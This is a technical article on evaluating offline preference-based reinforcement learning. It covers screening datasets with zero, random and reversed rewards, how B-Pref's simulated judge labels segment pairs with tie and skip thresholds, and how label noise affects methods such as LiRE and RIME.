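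Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, most of them on 15 D4RL walking datasets and 15 Meta-World robot-arm datasets. They compared the true reward with zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and reversed rewards, using five algorithms. They averaged the final results over ten seeds, with 50 test episodes for each.

The table shows six of the D4RL datasets and two of the algorithms, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) and Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC). The theory covers ATAC's form of pessimism. "Best wrong" is the highest score obtained with any of the three wrong rewards. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

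| Dataset | IQL, true | IQL, best wrong | ATAC, true | ATAC, best wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 43.7 | 36.1 | 47.4 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 94.8 | 70.8 | 91.5 | 46.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 61.0 | 16.5 | 101.5 | 77.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 109.2 | 94.5 | 104.2 | 106.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 57.7 | 15.5 | 85.7 | 67.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.0 | 106.2 | 105.9 | 96.8 |

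Wrong rewards did best where recordings of good behaviour last longer than recordings of bad behaviour. On hopper-medium, where a trajectory's return is almost proportional to its length, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward and between 91.5 and 94.0 with the wrong ones. Wrong rewards did worse on medium-replay data, where a policy can stay within the recorded behaviour in more ways, some of them bad. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias, and wrong rewards there mostly gave results similar to imitation.

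However, imitation can be enough for a high score. IQL selects actions by a weighting like AWR's, and with zero rewards it does little more than copy the data. On hopper-medium it scored 53.1 with zero rewards, and behaviour cloning scored 53.3. On walker2d-medium-expert, where the data are better, IQL scored 106.2 with zero rewards and behaviour cloning scored 103.0. ATAC scored 94.0 on hopper-medium with zero rewards, far above behaviour cloning, so the survival instinct must account for part of that score.

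On the two replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, IQL scores more than 40 points higher with true rewards than with wrong ones. This gap may not make the datasets suitable for testing preference methods with IQL, because the runs with wrong rewards also lacked the final steps of falls, which alone could account for the whole gap. When Li and colleagues removed those steps but kept the true reward, IQL's score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 61.0 to 6.1, lower than its score with zero rewards. On walker2d-medium-replay it fell from 57.7 to 0.7.

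ATAC gives a cleaner comparison because its score on hopper-medium-replay fell only from 101.5 to 99.4 without the endings. With the best wrong reward, it scored 77.2, so the true reward matters there, though only by about 22 points.

The researchers tuned one or two settings separately for each dataset and reward, choosing the values that performed best on the real task. This favours the wrong rewards, which would probably do worse if the settings were tuned only for the true reward. It is also a reason to repeat the test with one's own settings instead of relying on published figures.

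### Recent scores on D4RL locomotion

Preference-learning papers still use these datasets. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) includes D4RL locomotion alongside pen-turning and kitchen tasks. *PrefMoE* uses all six datasets in the table above, along with other tasks.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 108.1 on walker2d-medium-expert with labels from a scripted teacher. This high score may not reflect good preference learning, because in experiments by Li and colleagues, IQL scored 106.2 on the same dataset with zero rewards and 111.0 with true ones. True rewards therefore added only 4.8 points, and the new method's score has a standard deviation of 2.2 across five seeds. The two studies differ in their methods and settings, so the comparison is rough, and a firm conclusion would need a zero-reward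 run in the same pipeline that produced the 108.1.

A low score on walker2d-medium-expert can reveal a harmful reward, but a high score can't show that the labels helped. With human labels, the same method scored 90.8 on this dataset, well below IQL's result with zero rewards. IQL with random rewards scored even lower, at 71.5. Halfcheetah-medium-expert is more useful because IQL scores 24 points lower there with the best wrong reward than with the true one.

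Averaging scores over several locomotion datasets hides these differences. A method can gain a point on walker2d-medium-expert by imitating better and a point on halfcheetah-medium-expert by learning a better reward model, and both gains raise the average equally.

Yang and colleagues tested locomotion on the DeepMind Control Suite instead of D4RL, and one of their experiments suggests that rewards matter in their data. On two walker tasks, they gave the same pre-trained system either the true rewards or the predictions of a reward model trained on preferences. Returns were substantially lower with the predictions, so errors in the reward affected the policy, as a test of preference learning requires. A run with zero rewards would still be needed to establish the lowest score that counts as learning.

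### Robot-arm datasets that pass the test

Choi and colleagues screened their LiRE datasets by training IQL on each one with the true reward and with the three wrong rewards from Li and colleagues' study, using six seeds. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium-replay** | | | | |
| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
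| sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| **Medium-expert** | | | | |
| box-close | 65.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| sweep | 85.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
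| hammer | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

They also screened three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. On walker-walk, for instance, the true reward gave a return of 839.6, compared with 234.1 for the best wrong reward.

Box-close is close to ideal. A policy trained on a wrong reward almost never succeeds, so nearly any success must come from information in the learned reward. On drawer-open, a policy trained on zero rewards still opens the drawer about a quarter of the time. The dataset remains usable because the true reward adds 74 points, but a method's score has to be read from a higher starting point. One way to do this is to calculate the share of the gap that a method closes:

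$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{best wrong}}{\text{true} - \text{best wrong}}$$

A success rate of 60 per cent closes 64 per cent of the gap on box-close but only 46 per cent on drawer-open.

Drawer-open has another drawback, which a test with wrong rewards can't detect. An ordinary reward model trained on 500 labels already reaches 98 per cent success there, so a better method could improve on it very little. On box-close, the same kind of model reaches 10 per cent.

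On sweep-into, four of the five standard methods in the study had success rates between 20.5 and 25.9 per cent with 500 labels. Zero rewards give 24.7 per cent in the screening table, so the preferences had contributed nothing measurable to those results. The zero-reward result is especially useful here, because without it a reader might take those rates for modest progress.

Whether training succeeds with wrong rewards depends on the data as much as on the task. Li and colleagues also tested IQL on box-close, with different data, and it succeeded 58 per cent of the time with true rewards and 54 per cent with zero rewards. They generated their data with an expert program, mostly with added noise, and ended each episode when the robot succeeded. They note that Meta-World data without such endings generally lack the favourable bias, because every episode then has the same length. Choi and colleagues'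 replay buffers also include early attempts, which are poor examples to imitate.

The skill of the source agents is not a reliable guide to whether the reward matters either, so a builder has to run the test on each dataset. When collection ended, the agents were succeeding 78 per cent of the time on lever-pull and 61 per cent on drawer-open. Yet policies trained with zero rewards succeed 1.3 per cent of the time on lever-pull and 25.7 per cent on drawer-open.

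### A screening procedure

The three studies suggest the following procedure, to carry out before collecting labels:

1. **Train on the true reward and on four wrong ones.** Use zero, a constant equal to the average reward, random values between 0 and 1, and the true reward reversed. If episodes can end early, add a constant of the opposite sign, because a positive constant rewards long episodes and a negative one rewards short ones.
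2. **Treat endings and reward scaling identically in every run.** Use the same treatment in the later preference experiments. If removing the endings is unavoidable, remove them from the true-reward run as well.
3. **Use the offline algorithm that the preference methods will use, with the same settings.** Add a more pessimistic algorithm such as ATAC if other people are likely to use the dataset with algorithms of their choice.
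4. **Include behaviour cloning and a random policy.** Behaviour cloning shows how much of the score is available from imitation, and a random policy gives the bottom of the scale.
5. **Run at least six seeds per reward, and ten if the gap is small.** A run took Li and colleagues about 5.5 hours on a cloud machine, so five rewards with six seeds each would need about 165 machine-hours per dataset.
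6. **Compare the true reward with the best of the wrong ones.** Publish both scores with the dataset, so that readers can calculate the share of the gap that a method closes.

It matters that the last step uses the best wrong reward. Li and colleagues propose a measure of data bias that uses the worst one:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\ 0\right)}$$

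J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the returns with each wrong reward. The measure suits its purpose of finding data that are safe with any reward, but it can make unsuitable data look harmless to someone screening for preference learning. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL scored 109.2 with the true reward, 94.5 with reversed rewards and 52.8 with zero rewards. If J* is 100, the bias is only 2.1, even though reversing the rewards lowered the score by less than 15 points.

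A method that learns directly from preferences has no reward to replace, so the natural equivalent is to train it on shuffled labels. Shuffling labels is also a useful extra control for methods with a reward model. Random rewards differ from step to step and largely average out, whereas a badly trained reward model gives similar scores to similar states and can steer a policy consistently in the wrong direction.

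The 20 per cent threshold that Shin and colleagues set for the gap is lenient, because it can admit a dataset on which a constant reward gives nearly 80 per cent of the true reward's improvement over random behaviour. It is safer to require that no wrong reward gives more than half of that improvement. The gap should also be large compared with the noise. On box-close with 500 labels, LiRE's success rate varied by 18.5 points. If this is a standard deviation over six runs, the difference between two equally variable methods has a standard error of about 11 points. The gap should then be at least four standard errors, or about 43 points, so that a difference of half the gap is at least two standard errors and stands out from the noise.

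All eleven robot-arm datasets in the screening table meet both requirements if a random policy's success rate is close to zero and the noise is similar to that on box-close. With ATAC, none of the six D4RL datasets meets the first requirement. Halfcheetah-medium-expert comes closest, and its best wrong reward achieves 51 per cent of the true reward's score. With IQL, only the Hopper and Walker2d replay datasets meet the first requirement, and a builder would have to repeat those runs with the endings left in before relying on the result.

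## Labelling a pair by its return

Once a set of recordings has passed the screening, a judge can label pairs of segments from it. The simplest, error-free judge always prefers the segment with the larger return. Lee and colleagues built this rule into SimTeacher, the labelling program of their B-Pref benchmark. They added a tie rule for pairs with nearly equal returns and a skip rule for pairs in which both returns are too low. SimTeacher also has options to make random errors and to give more weight to recent steps, but both are turned off for the error-free judge.

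### The procedure

With both optional rules on, the error-free judge works like this:

```
input: trajectories with rewards, segment length H,
       skip threshold d_skip, tie threshold d_tie

repeat until there are enough labels:
    A, B = two segments of H steps, in random order
    R_A  = sum of the ground-truth rewards in A
    R_B  = sum of the ground-truth rewards in B

    if max(R_A, R_B) < d_skip:     go on to the next pair
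    else if |R_A - R_B| < d_tie:   label = (0.5, 0.5)
    else if R_A > R_B:             label = (1, 0)
    else:                          label = (0, 1)

    store the states and actions of A and B, and the label
```

The judge applies the skip rule first, so it discards two equally poor segments instead of labelling them a tie. The last line leaves out the rewards. The two returns are worth saving in a separate file that the learner never reads, so that the builder can change a threshold later without recomputing them.

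In an example robot-arm task, each step gives a reward from 0 to 10 and each segment has 25 steps, so returns lie between 0 and 250. Segments X, Y and Z have returns of 50, 118 and 126, and the tie threshold is 12.5.

| Pair | Difference in return | Verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 68 | Y is better | (0, 1) |
| X, Z | 76 | Z is better | (0, 1) |
| Y, Z | 8 | Tie | (0.5, 0.5) |

B-Pref stores each label as a pair of weights, while *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a single number: 0 if the first segment is better, 1 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie. Reading the first B-Pref weight as this number reverses every label except the ties.

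### Choosing the tie threshold

A gap of 8 points is small in this task but could be enormous in another, so B-Pref scales the threshold to the agent's performance:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{H}{T} \cdot R_{\text{avg}}$$

Lee and colleagues count two segments as tied if their returns differ by less than ε · (H/T) · R_avg, where H is the segment length, T is the episode length and R_avg is the average return of the agent's current policy over an episode. They set ε to 0.1, so the threshold is a tenth of the return of an average segment.

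Choi and colleagues took their threshold of 12.5 from this formula. They assumed an agent of medium skill that earns 5 points per step, half the maximum. An average segment of 25 steps then has a return of 125, and a tenth of that is 12.5.

In B-Pref the agent improves during labelling, so the threshold rises. While the agent averages 2 points per step, the threshold is 5 and the judge prefers Z to Y. Once the average passes 3.2, the same two segments tie. An offline dataset has no current policy, so its builder has to fix a reference level. Choi and colleagues used the middle of the reward scale. If the recordings in a dataset average only 2 points per step, a threshold of 12.5 is a quarter of the average segment's return, much coarser than the threshold of 5 that B-Pref's rule would give.

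Choi and colleagues also varied the threshold for LiRE, which sorts segments into ranked lists and trains on pairs taken from them. Smaller thresholds gave better policies. With 500 labels and a threshold of 12.5, LiRE succeeded 67 per cent of the time on button-press-topdown, compared with 37 per cent for a similar model trained on separate pairs. At a threshold of 25, the two performed about equally well. The authors attribute the gain at smaller thresholds to finer labels, which give LiRE more information about how strongly the judge prefers one segment to another.

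Another reason may be that LiRE assumes Y ties with W whenever Y ties with Z and Z ties with W. A judge with a threshold breaks this assumption even when it makes no errors. If W has a return of 134, it ties with Z but beats Y by 16 points. LiRE can group all three and then train on a tie between Y and W that the judge would not have declared. A wider threshold allows larger mistakes of this kind, though Choi and colleagues did not measure their effect.

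Tie labels can also help. Lee and colleagues found that agents learning to control a four-legged robot did better when the judge declared ties, or skipped pairs, than when it had to choose a winner every time. This is probably because a forced choice hides how close the pair was. The usual loss falls as the predicted gap widens, so it pushes Y and Z apart just as it does X and Z, although the true gaps are 8 and 76 respectively. However, those agents were gathering new behaviour as they learned, and neither experiment settles which threshold is best for an ordinary reward model trained offline, so it makes sense to test more than one.

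### How to cut the segments

Theoretical papers usually compare whole trajectories, while experiments mostly compare segments. Each label gives the learner one piece of information, which covers 500 unknown rewards for a 500-step trajectory but only 25 for a 25-step segment.

The disadvantage is that a segment's return depends heavily on where the segment starts and doesn't include what happens afterwards. X might show an arm moving straight towards a drawer handle from far away, while Z shows an arm that starts beside the handle and does nothing useful. The judge prefers Z because its return is higher, even though the arm in X acted better. Labelling by regret instead of return is meant to address this.

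B-Pref uses 25-step segments for the Meta-World robot-arm tasks and 50-step segments for the DeepMind Control Suite. If the segment length changes, a fixed tie threshold should change in proportion, because 12.5 points is half a point per step over 25 steps but only a quarter of a point per step over 50.

Lee and colleagues compare only segments of equal length, because return depends partly on length. A 30-step segment that earns 4 points per step has a return of 120, so it would beat a 25-step segment that earns 4.7 points per step and has a return of 117.5. Negative rewards favour shorter segments instead. If the reward is −1 at every step, a segment that ends when the robot falls after 10 steps has a return of −10 and would beat one where the robot walks for all 25 steps, which has a return of −25.

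This is a problem for tasks in which episodes end early, since the recording of a fall may be too short to fill a segment. There are three common-sense remedies, each with a drawback:

- Leaving out short segments removes many of the falls.
- Filling the missing steps with zero reward penalises a fall if rewards are positive, but favours it if they are negative.
- Comparing the average reward per step removes the length bias, but ignores the fact that the episode ended.

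Whichever remedy the builder picks, the reward model has to add up or average its predictions the same way. Otherwise, it will fit a different rule from the one that produced the labels.

The error-free judge and the reward model's Bradley-Terry formula both count every step equally, but the agent's own training normally discounts later rewards, often by 1 per cent per step. Applying that discount to the labels can change the label when two returns are close. If Y earns all its reward in the first half of the segment and Z earns its reward in the second half, their discounted returns could be about 112 and 105, which reverses their order. With a threshold of 12.5 they tie either way, so discounting matters little for short segments. In a 200-step segment, however, the last step would count only 14 per cent as much as the first.

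### Sparse rewards and ties at zero

Lee and colleagues restricted B-Pref to dense rewards, which give the agent some feedback at almost every step. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as reaching a goal, and most segments contain no such event. If each step has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of a reward, the proportions are as follows:

| Segment length | Segments with any reward | Pairs with both returns zero |
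|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.9% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 81.9% |
| 200 | 33.0% | 44.9% |

Longer segments help, but less than the table indicates. In practice, rewards tend to come in clusters, for instance while an agent stays at the goal, so fewer segments contain a reward than if rewards were spread out.

Without a tie label, the label for a pair whose returns are both zero depends on how the comparison handles equality. In B-Pref's formula for the error-free judge, the first segment wins if its return is larger and the second wins "otherwise", so the second wins every tie. The noise-free rule in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also counts a tie against the first trajectory. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) uses "greater than or equal to", which gives ties to the first.

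SimTeacher's own pseudocode never declares a tie when the tie threshold is zero, because a difference of zero is not less than zero. Instead, it draws a winner using the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each of two equal returns a probability of one half, however consistent the judge is. The formula and the pseudocode therefore disagree about every exact tie. Scaling the threshold to the agent's average return does not always help, since that average is zero for an agent that has never earned a reward. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the tie rule fixes this.

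With 25-step segments and the "otherwise" rule, the second segment would be labelled as preferred in about 95 per cent of the pairs in the example above. A reward model scores each segment separately, so it cannot learn to favour a position. If the order within pairs is random, the labels for pairs in which both segments have zero return are random too. Only about 48 of 500 labels would then carry information about the task, and a flexible network could memorise the rest.

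Ties do more damage when the segments are not in random order. If a script always puts the skilled agent's segment first, every tie is labelled as a preference for the weaker agent's segment, and the reward model learns to reward whatever distinguishes that agent's behaviour.

The bias also makes held-out labels unreliable for evaluating a model. A rule that always outputs "second" would match 95 per cent of them, while the true reward function would match only about 55 per cent, if each of its ties counts as half a correct answer.

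Breaking ties at random removes the bias but leaves the labels noisy. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), a paper on language models, assumes that people choose at random when forced to pick between two equally good answers. Recording the tie is better because the label is accurate and the learner can use it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, measured how often B-Pref's tie rule applies in ten DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with ε = 0.1. Ties were common in eight of the tasks. The rate was highest in a task where the agent has to steer a ball to a central target, where more than 95 per cent of pairs were tied. The lowest rate in any task was 5 per cent.

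In the ball task, two failed attempts both had a true reward of zero but received different scores from the learned reward function. An added loss term therefore penalises the squared difference between the predicted rewards of tied segments. Adding this term to PEBBLE, a standard method for learning from preferences during interaction, raised the average return from 1 to 677, compared with 897 for an agent trained on the true reward. On a hopping task that also had few strict preferences, the return rose from 0.2 to 20, still far below the 254 achieved with the true reward. The reported average gain of 40,490 per cent on the ball task is so large mostly because the original methods scored close to zero.

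Ties alone cannot define a task, because a constant reward satisfies all of them. Liu and colleagues found that learning from both ties and strict preferences worked best, followed by strict preferences alone and then ties alone. Their agents could collect new behaviour, so an early success could lead to more informative comparisons. An offline learner cannot do this, so it may gain less from ties.

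### Negative rewards and the skip rule

B-Pref's skip rule, as printed, discards a pair if the larger of its two returns is below a threshold. B-Pref lists a threshold of zero for its error-free judge, apparently to turn the rule off. This works when rewards are never negative, but otherwise the rule removes every pair in which both returns are negative.

Subtracting 10 from every reward in the robot-arm example shows how arbitrary this is. The returns of X, Y and Z become −200, −132 and −124. The differences between them don't change, yet the judge now discards all three pairs. This problem occurs in practice in HalfCheetah, where a random policy averages a return of about −286 per episode. The judge would discard many of the pairs from recordings of random behaviour, and the rest would be an unrepresentative sample.

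B-Pref's scaled thresholds also fail when the average return is negative. After the subtraction, an average segment in the example has a return of −125, so both thresholds become −12.5. The size of a difference can't be less than a negative number, so no pair counts as a tie. The skip rule discards every pair in which neither segment averages within half a point of the maximum reward per step.

Setting the skip rule's threshold to minus infinity, or deleting the line, turns the rule off. If the rules stay on, it is safer to base the tie threshold on the spread of segment returns, such as 5 per cent of their range, and the skip threshold on a percentile. Adding a constant to the reward then doesn't change which pairs are treated as ties or skipped.

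The skip rule has a legitimate use when rewards are positive. With a threshold of 12.5, it would discard a pair with returns of 4 and 11 on the grounds that neither segment shows the desired behaviour. In a sparse-reward task, any small positive threshold removes every pair in which both returns are zero, and someone building an offline dataset can draw replacements. But skipping pairs leaves the learner without labels showing which of two failures was closer to success. A dataset's documentation should state how many pairs the judge skipped and whether they counted towards the feedback budget.

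### What the label keeps and what it loses

A strict label keeps the order of two returns and very little else:

| Lost information | Example | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | X against Y (50 and 118), or X against a perfect segment (50 and 250) | None |
| Timing of the reward | A return of 50 from 2 points at every step, or from 10 points at five steps | None |
| Constant shift | 10 points less at every step | None, if lengths are equal and the skip rule is off |

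The tie rule preserves a little information about the margin between the returns. A strict label means the returns differ by at least 12.5, and a tie means they differ by less. The usual loss does not use this threshold and treats all strict labels alike.

Many labels can recover some of what a single label loses, but no number of labels on equal-length segments can reveal a constant shift in the reward. Ren and Xie point out that adding the same amount to every trajectory's return does not change which policy is best. They assume that all trajectories have the same length, and the conclusion fails if episodes can end early. A learned reward that is negative at every step can then favour falling over, like the reversed reward in the walker example.

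Comparisons between segments of unequal length would contain information about a constant shift in the reward. Adding 1 to every reward adds 25 to the return of a full 25-step segment, but only 10 to the return of one that ends when the robot falls after 10 steps. Cutting all segments to the same length avoids the length bias but also removes this information in the tasks where the shift matters.

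### What a learner can still recover

Ren and Xie analyse how many more trajectories a learner needs when one judgement per trajectory replaces step-by-step rewards. A learner that sees every reward needs at least on the order of H³/ε² trajectories in the worst case to come within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps. With a single noisy total per trajectory, this rises to H⁴/ε². The extra factor of H appears even with two actions and deterministic transitions, so it comes from compressing H rewards into one number. Their bound for preference labels grows at the same rate.

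These results rely on the return being a sum. Ren and Xie also consider an outcome that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. With this outcome, the number of trajectories needed in the worst case doubles with every additional step. For 25 steps, their bound implies that no method can guarantee an average shortfall below one eighth with fewer than about eight million trajectories. Comparing two such outcomes gives no more information than seeing both, so preference labels could not reduce this number.

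The positive result for preferences has several assumptions that a typical automatically labelled dataset does not meet:

| Assumption in the proof | Typical dataset |
|---|---|
| The judge chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities | The judge always prefers the larger return |
| Each comparison has a winner | Some comparisons are ties |
| Trajectories are complete and equally long | The judge compares segments, and episodes may end early |
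| Pairs are independent samples from one behaviour policy | Several agents supply the data, and the builder may select pairs |
| The data cover what the best policy would do | This depends on the source agents |
| The learner's models can represent the true reward and the values that follow from it | Nobody can verify this for a neural network |

The proof also takes rewards between 0 and 1, but a builder can rescale the rewards to meet that condition.

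The assumption of a random judge matters because the randomness lets the learner work out how far apart two returns are. If a judge prefers Z to Y in 60 per cent of many repeated comparisons, the learner can calculate the difference between their returns from that percentage. An error-free judge gives the same answer every time, so repeating the comparison adds no information.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly make a similar assumption. They require the probability of preferring a trajectory to rise with how much its return exceeds the other's, at a rate that stays above zero over the whole range of possible return differences. They define κ as 1 divided by the lowest such rate and require it to be finite. For an error-free judge, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so κ is infinite.

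Adding Bradley-Terry randomness does not bring the theory much closer to practice when returns are large. In the robot-arm example, a judge that applied the formula to the raw returns would prefer Z to Y 99.97 per cent of the time. With returns up to 250, κ would be finite but greater than 10¹⁰⁸.

If the judge makes no errors, each strict label rules out every reward function that would order the two segments the other way. Experiments suggest that enough of these labels can work nearly as well as the true rewards. With 1,000 labels on the box-close replay data, LiRE succeeded 89 per cent of the time, close to the 93 per cent that Choi and colleagues obtained with the true rewards. An ordinary reward model trained on the same number of labels, but with separately drawn pairs, reached only 17 per cent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the judge labels and how the learner uses them.

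## Judges that err or use another criterion

Unlike the error-free judge, people make mistakes, change their minds about close pairs, and may remember the end of a clip better than its beginning. A method that works only when every label is right may fail with human labels, so Lee and colleagues built several kinds of error into B-Pref's labelling program. Other researchers object to the criterion itself, arguing that a judge should compare the quality of the decisions in two segments instead of adding up the rewards.

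### B-Pref's imperfect judges

After applying its skip and tie rules, SimTeacher computes a weighted sum of the rewards in each segment and draws a winner at random:

$$G(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t \qquad\qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)]\right)}$$

It then reverses the label with a fixed probability. The second formula is the Bradley-Terry model with an added constant β, which sets how reliable the judge is. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the judge approaches the error-free one. Each imperfect judge changes one setting of the error-free judge:

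| Judge | β | Discount γ | Chance of a flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | Infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice ("Stoc") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistaken ("Mistake") | Infinite | 1 | 0.1 |
| Short-sighted ("Myopic") | Infinite | 0.9 | 0 |

The paper's appendix gives the mistaken judge a flip probability of 0, which would make it identical to the error-free judge. This is presumably a misprint, and the value to copy is the 0.1 given in the main text.

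The short-sighted judge gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the one after it, which is the reverse of the discounting used to train an agent. In a 25-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 70 per cent of the weight, compared with 40 per cent under equal weighting. Suppose one segment earns 8 points per step for 15 steps and then nothing, while another earns nothing for 15 steps and then 8 points per step. Their returns are 120 and 80, but their weighted sums are 22 and 52, so the judge prefers the second. In a 50-step segment, the first half carries only about 7 per cent of the weight, so the same discount makes labels for longer segments reflect their returns less accurately.

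If the short-sighted judge mislabels a pair, it mislabels that pair every time, so extra labels do not average out its errors the way they can average out random flips.

Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time but note that a user can combine them. However, the skip and tie rules use plain sums even when the judge is short-sighted. The two segments above differ by 40 points under the tie rule, but by 30 in the other direction when the short-sighted judge compares them. A builder who combines the settings should use the same sum for both rules and the verdict.

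### Why β depends on the reward scale

A value of β has no meaning until one knows the size of the rewards. These are the chances that the judge prefers the segment with the higher return:

| Difference in return | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% | 52% |
| 68 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 66% |

Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β = 1 gives judges of different accuracy in B-Pref's two groups of tasks. A 25-step segment of a Meta-World task can earn up to 250 points, while a 50-step segment in the DeepMind Control Suite can earn at most 50. If the returns of two segments differ by 1 per cent of the maximum, the judge picks the better one 92 per cent of the time in Meta-World and 62 per cent of the time in the Control Suite.

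It is safer to choose β from the data. If d is the median difference in return between the segments of a pair, and the judge should be right with probability p on such a pair, then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{d} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a median difference of 40 points and a probability of 0.9, this gives β = 0.055. The builder should also publish the share of labels that differ from the error-free judge's because, unlike β, it is comparable across tasks.

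### What wrong labels did to B-Pref's agents

B-Pref's own results, from 2021, are for agents that kept acting during labelling. Lee and colleagues trained agents with two methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with the mistaken and random-choice judges. The tie and skip rules, however, helped on the four-legged robot, as the previous section described.

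The usual loss helps explain why a few flipped labels can do a lot of damage. If a reward model scores one segment 8 higher than the other, a correct label adds 0.0003 to the loss and a flipped one adds 8. If the difference is only 0.2, a correct label adds 0.60 and a flipped one adds 0.80. On an easy pair, a flipped label therefore influences training far more than a correct one, and uniform flipping is as likely to affect easy pairs as hard ones.

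*Label smoothing* is a common remedy for wrong labels. It replaces the label weights of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, so the loss is lowest at a predicted lead of 2.9 instead of continuing to fall as the lead grows. Lee and colleagues tried it on one of the walking tasks with 500 labels from the judge that makes mistakes, but it helped only marginally.

Flipping also removes information. If both answers to a question are equally likely in advance, a label that is wrong 10 per cent of the time carries 53 per cent as much information as a reliable one. This falls to 12 per cent when the error rate is 30 per cent, and to 3 per cent when it is 40 per cent. By this measure, a method that fails with 500 labels at a 40 per cent flip rate has received only as much information as about 15 reliable labels would provide.

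### Flipped labels in an offline test

Choi and colleagues ran a similar test offline. They reversed each strict label with a probability between 0 and 0.3, and turned each tie into a strict label with the same probability, split equally between the two directions. SimTeacher never changes ties, so datasets made by the two methods can contain different errors even if both have "10 per cent noise".

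Noise reduced LiRE's success rate less than that of a comparable reward model trained on separately drawn pairs. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30 per cent noise did better than the other model with none. In the study's noise-free tests with 500 labels, LiRE succeeded on that task 96 per cent of the time and the other model 70 per cent.

LiRE's way of building lists probably limits the damage from a wrong judgement. It places a new segment by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Suppose a segment belongs in 90th place out of 100, counting from the worst, and the first comparison wrongly sends it to the lower half. If the later answers are correct, they move it up to about 50th place. It is still ordered correctly relative to the bottom half and the top ten, so most of the training pairs that LiRE derives from its position are correct.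 This explanation is an inference, and it assumes that errors are independent. If the judge made the same kind of mistake at every comparison, the later answers would not move the segment back up.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Uniform flipping assumes that a judge is as likely to confuse a skilled walk with a fall as to confuse two similar walks. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed flip probability with one that depends on the pair. They tested eight patterns of error, including these:

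- **Similarity:** the judge gets a pair wrong if the two segments are close to each other, either in the raw recordings or in a compressed version that a neural network produces.
- **Magnitude:** the judge errs if the segments differ greatly in one feature. In the walking tasks this is the torque at the joints, on the theory that violent movement confuses a viewer.
- **Margin:** the judge errs if the learner's current reward model predicts almost equal returns. The paper calls this uncertainty-aware noise.
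- **Hybrid:** a weighted mixture of the margin pattern and one of the others.

For each pattern, they made 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the labels wrong and trained agents on three walking and running tasks, with five runs per setting. They repeated the experiment for most patterns on three robot-arm tasks. The agents gathered new behaviour as they learned, so none of these results are for offline learning.

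The main learner was RIME, which Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, designed to withstand uniformly flipped labels. RIME checks each label against the reward model's own prediction. It trains on labels with a loss below a threshold, ignores those above it, and reverses those above a second, higher threshold. The reasoning is that if the loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ, the loss on a flipped label must be at least about

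$$-\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If correct labels have a loss of at most ρ = 0.1, flipped labels have a loss of at least 2.35, so there is a wide gap between them. But if the reward model gives both segments of even one correctly labelled pair an equal chance of being preferred, ρ is at least 0.69. A flipped label on such a pair also has a loss of 0.69, so the filter can't distinguish it from a correct one. Errors on pairs with a small predicted margin should therefore be the hardest to detect.

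The final returns of agents trained with RIME partly bear this out:

| Task and share of wrong labels | Uniform | Similarity | Magnitude | Margin | Magnitude and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 777 | 905 | 918 | 728 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 517 | 625 | 498 | 338 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 652 | 585 | 642 | 550 | 522 |
| HalfCheetah, 30% | 473 | 381 | 440 | 182 | 403 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 | 443 | 568 | 460 | 478 |
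| Quadruped, 30% | 313 | 214 | 216 | 195 | 130 |

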